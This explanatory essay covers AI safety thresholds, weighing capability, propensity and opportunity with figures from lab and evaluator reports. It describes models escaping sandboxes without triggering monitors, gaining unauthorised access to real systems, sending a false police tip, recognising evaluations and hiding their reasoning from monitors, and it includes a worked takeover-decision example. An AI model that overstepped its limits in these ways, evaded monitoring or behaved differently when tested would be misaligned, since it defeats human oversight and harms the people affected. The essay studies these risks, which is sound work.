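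Fable and Mythos are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only organisations and people that Anthropic has vetted can use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version. The two products have the same underlying capacity, so we can't learn from a capability test of the model which of them is safer to offer to the public.

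Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement. One of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 used a problem about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but asks what score would have been high enough.

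Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about another threshold, for models that speed up AI research. In September, Anthropic wrote that its measures didn't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold, which is meant to be reached before the danger arises.

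OpenAI also uses capability thresholds. In August 2026 it paused parts of the development of its Astra model, which had crossed a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that the model was still on track for wide release.

The effect of a threshold depends on what the company that set it has promised to do when a model crosses it. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's record on safety, complains that version 3 of the company's policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, in an exchange that Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

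The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for AI also covers propensities. Romero and colleagues cite it as a reason for building their battery of questions. They argue that comparing a task's demands with a system's capabilities isn't enough to predict how the system will behave, especially when it acts among people or other agents.

Anthropic doesn't rely on capability alone either. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* (aims or behaviour that a model's developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after models had misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from that month argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company would probably prevent much of the harm if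 a model did misbehave.

### Finding the upper limit

A limit on harm is useful for a rule only if someone can say roughly where it lies. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities, but couldn't establish one and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, though it misread some subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded from these tests, past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

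Something similar had happened in February, when Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Models were already scoring near the maximum on most autonomy tests, so the finding about capability rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

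A model's successes on tests give only a lower bound on its capacity, but a safety rule needs an upper bound. When models failed nearly every hard task, the gap between the two bounds seemed small. A model that passes all the hard tasks might be only slightly more capable than the tasks require, or far more capable. If elicitation is weak, a model's capacity may be above a threshold even when its test scores are below it.

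Propensity is probably still harder to bound than capacity. Evaluators can find out whether a model can break into a certain kind of computer by asking it to try, giving it good tools and rewarding success. To find out whether it would do so unasked, they have to guess which situations might lead it to, and they may miss one.

### Able but unwilling

Judging a system's danger by its capability overstates the danger when the system can do harm but rarely does. Claude Mythos 5.2 is better than Mythos 5 on most measures, and METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above even the version between them on tasks with checkable answers. Yet *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that it was much less likely than Mythos 5 to overstep its limits in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. In a deliberately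 weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

Mythos 5.2 did this about a thirteenth as often, but it may be better at escaping when it tries. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a program monitored their actions. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. When it tried to escape the least protected sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for the models AISI had tested earlier.

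If refusals were equally common in that sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs there (0.36 × 0.45). That figure describes how the tested version responds to a request to escape. The 45% is more relevant if the concern is a thief who steals the model and trains away its refusals.

Low rates of misbehaviour are also less reassuring if a model suspects it is being tested. In one set of tests described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. In Anthropic's own audits, awareness of a test shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema points out that the company doesn't estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Some of the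 fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore come from recognising tests better.

### Access to the outside world

A system that is able and inclined to do something harmful may still lack the *opportunity*, meaning the access, permissions and absence of supervision it would need. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet.

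Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no other case as serious, a rate of about one incident in 120 million transcripts. By contrast, in an AISI test, Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, and those actions affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases.

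Neither rate alone shows how likely a model is to misbehave when it gets the chance. Anthropic looked more closely at only the 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts that had enough signs of internet access, and many of those may have involved tasks unrelated to hacking. AISI's test combined access, a hacking task and reduced safeguards, so its rate is probably too high for ordinary use.

In a letter to Congress, Anthropic described incidents of this kind as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from that position. The letter emphasized opportunity, which explains why a simulated attack could reach a real computer. But opportunity can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 stayed within the test's scope in 34 of AISI's 43 runs, all of which had internet access. METR (2026) looks for evidence of propensity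 in real incidents by rating how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and how deceptive it was.

If access is easy enough, a system needs very little skill to cause trouble. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in October in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little damage, though the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Sending it required roughly the ability to fill in an online form. Capability thresholds for weapons, hacking or AI research wouldn't have flagged Haiku as a concern.

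### Intelligence and power

Much of what people can do depends on what others let them do. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in May 2026, begins with a conversation in which he proposed defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. The other person replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin.

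Patel took this to show that the definition really describes power. One could define intelligence more narrowly, as skill with abstract ideas, but then the most intelligent people, such as physicists, aren't the most powerful. If power comes mainly from authority that other people accept, as Patel argues, training an AI system to write better code may give it little power.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the danger comes from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They think people can limit how much power an AI system gets even if its capabilities keep growing. On this view, safety rules should depend more on a system's permissions than on its test scores.

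Readers of Patel's essay replied that intelligence can strongly influence power without being the only influence. One reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Charisma, ambition and willingness to take risks matter too, so the most powerful people needn't be the most intelligent, even if intelligence helps everyone who wants power.

This reply is convincing up to a point. Patel's examples are all people, whose abilities vary over a fairly narrow range compared with what is possible for machines. A weak link between intelligence and power among presidents and physicists is poor evidence about a system that can do in an hour what takes a team of engineers a month.

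A skilled system can also gain access that nobody meant to grant. A person usually has to persuade others to hand over authority, but a program that finds a flaw in a bank's software may be able to give itself permissions. Patel's argument is stronger for systems that can't do this, or that operate behind good security, because their owners can reduce the danger by withholding permissions.

Owners also hand over authority because it saves them work. One of Calvin's complaints about Anthropic is that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks, which Amodei regards as ordinary business. A model can gain this kind of influence without scheming, because people find it useful. Managers give more capable models more opportunity to act, so a prediction based on today's permissions will soon be out of date.

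### Many agents at once

Patel also mentions Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Trevithick gained little power from the invention, but Britain had many such inventors, and Patel thinks they helped it build an empire. Patel expects automated companies to overtake their rivals through ordinary competition, not through one AI outwitting everybody.

One reader accepted this picture but wasn't reassured, because AI systems can copy themselves, share what they have learned and communicate with each other more easily than with people. On this view, even a single model is something like a group.

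Rules based on testing one copy of a model at a time can miss what many copies could do. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a certain system. A test would probably classify it as unable to. If 300 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The chance depends heavily on whether the copies' attempts are independent. If the copies all try the same method and a single patch defeats it, they fail together, and the chance stays close to 1%. Copies of one model are likely to share many weaknesses, but different prompts and some randomness can lead them to try different things. The true figure could lie anywhere between 1% and the figure for fully independent attempts.

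Having more agents also adds less to some dangers than to others. Three hundred agents can try 300 passwords, but 300 agents that all lack some essential piece of biological knowledge may still be unable to design a virus. A capability threshold for a single model is therefore a better guide to dangers like virus design than to dangers like password guessing.

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton, who left the team that August, mentions that hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The incident shows that the number of agents matters in practice as well as in theory, but those agents may not have been weak, so it isn't a clear example of many modest systems achieving what one couldn't.

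### Why multiplying can mislead

Harm of this kind needs capacity, propensity and opportunity, but multiplying the three can give a misleading estimate of danger. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software and worries that it might destroy the company's customer records. In every 1,000 tasks, the agent has permission to change the records in 100 and tries to wipe them in 50, perhaps because a clean start looks like the quickest way to fix a fault. When it tries with permission, it also destroys the backups one time in five.

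Opportunity is then 0.1, propensity 0.05 and capacity 0.2. Their product is 0.001, or an estimated one disaster per 1,000 tasks. This estimate is correct only if the agent is equally likely to attempt a wipe whether or not it has permission.

| When the 50 attempts happen | Attempts with permission | Disasters per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often with and without permission | 5 | 1 |
| Only when the agent has permission | 50 | 10 |
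| Only when the agent lacks permission | 0 | 0 |

The middle row is realistic. Staff may give the agent wide permissions for the hardest repairs, and those may also be the repairs where it is most likely to attempt a wipe. The company would then have ten times as many disasters as the multiplication predicts. To predict the number correctly, the company needs to know how often the agent attempts a wipe *when it has permission* and how often those attempts succeed, rather than the averages over all tasks.

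A change in one quantity can also change the others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith told Patel that, where power is fairly widely distributed, whether an AI would try to take over depends on what it would gain, how likely it is to succeed and how good its alternative is. Its chance of success and its alternative depend on its capacity and circumstances, so its propensity to attempt a takeover does too.

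For example, suppose an agent values a successful takeover at 10, a failed one at −5 and carrying on with its work at 0. If its chance of success is *p*, trying is worth:

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

This is positive only if *p* is above one third. At a 30% chance of success, the agent never tries, so evaluators would record a propensity of zero. If an upgrade raises the chance to 40%, the agent always tries. Someone who treated propensity as fixed would multiply the new capacity by the old propensity and still get zero.

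The agent's decision also depends on the value of the alternative. If carrying on with its work were worth 2, the agent would need a chance of success above 7/15, or about 47%, before it tried, so it would keep working even after the upgrade. Real language models may not weigh costs and benefits so neatly, but the example shows why a model that behaved well at one level of capability may not do so at the next.

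Capacity can also create opportunity, as when a model that is good at hacking escapes from a sandbox. The product estimates how often something goes wrong, but not how bad it is. Two systems could have the same product even though one might send a false tip to the police and the other might help make a weapon.

### When weakness is the reassurance

A lack of capacity can be a good reason to call a system safe. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed little risk of catastrophic harm. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of their safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

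Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

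METR had used similar reasoning a year earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Those models are much weaker than the models of July 2026. METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because of what the models couldn't do.

This kind of reassurance weakens quickly as models improve. Suppose a model will have one real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, and people will accept a risk of 1 in 10,000. If an attempt would succeed only 1 time in 10,000, they don't need to know how likely the model is to try, because even a model that was certain to try would be within the limit.

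If the chance of success rises to 1 in 100, evaluators need evidence that the chance of an attempt is no more than 1 in 100. If it rises to 1 in 2, the chance of an attempt must be no more than 1 in 5,000. A rule of thumb in statistics is that if something never happens in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/*n*. Evaluators would therefore need about 300 test runs without an attempt in the first case and about 15,000 in the second. They would also need the model to behave in those runs as it would with a real opportunity.

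That last condition becomes harder to meet as models get better at recognising tests. In its March review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that this ability might weaken alignment assessments.

Supervision also gets harder as models become more capable. One way to supervise a model is to read the reasoning it writes down, but some models now need to write down much less. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

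As capability grows, a developer needs better evidence about propensity and opportunity, but both become harder to establish. The developer also can't gather this evidence once and keep relying on it. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If they do, 15,000 clean runs with one model may be weak evidence about its successor.
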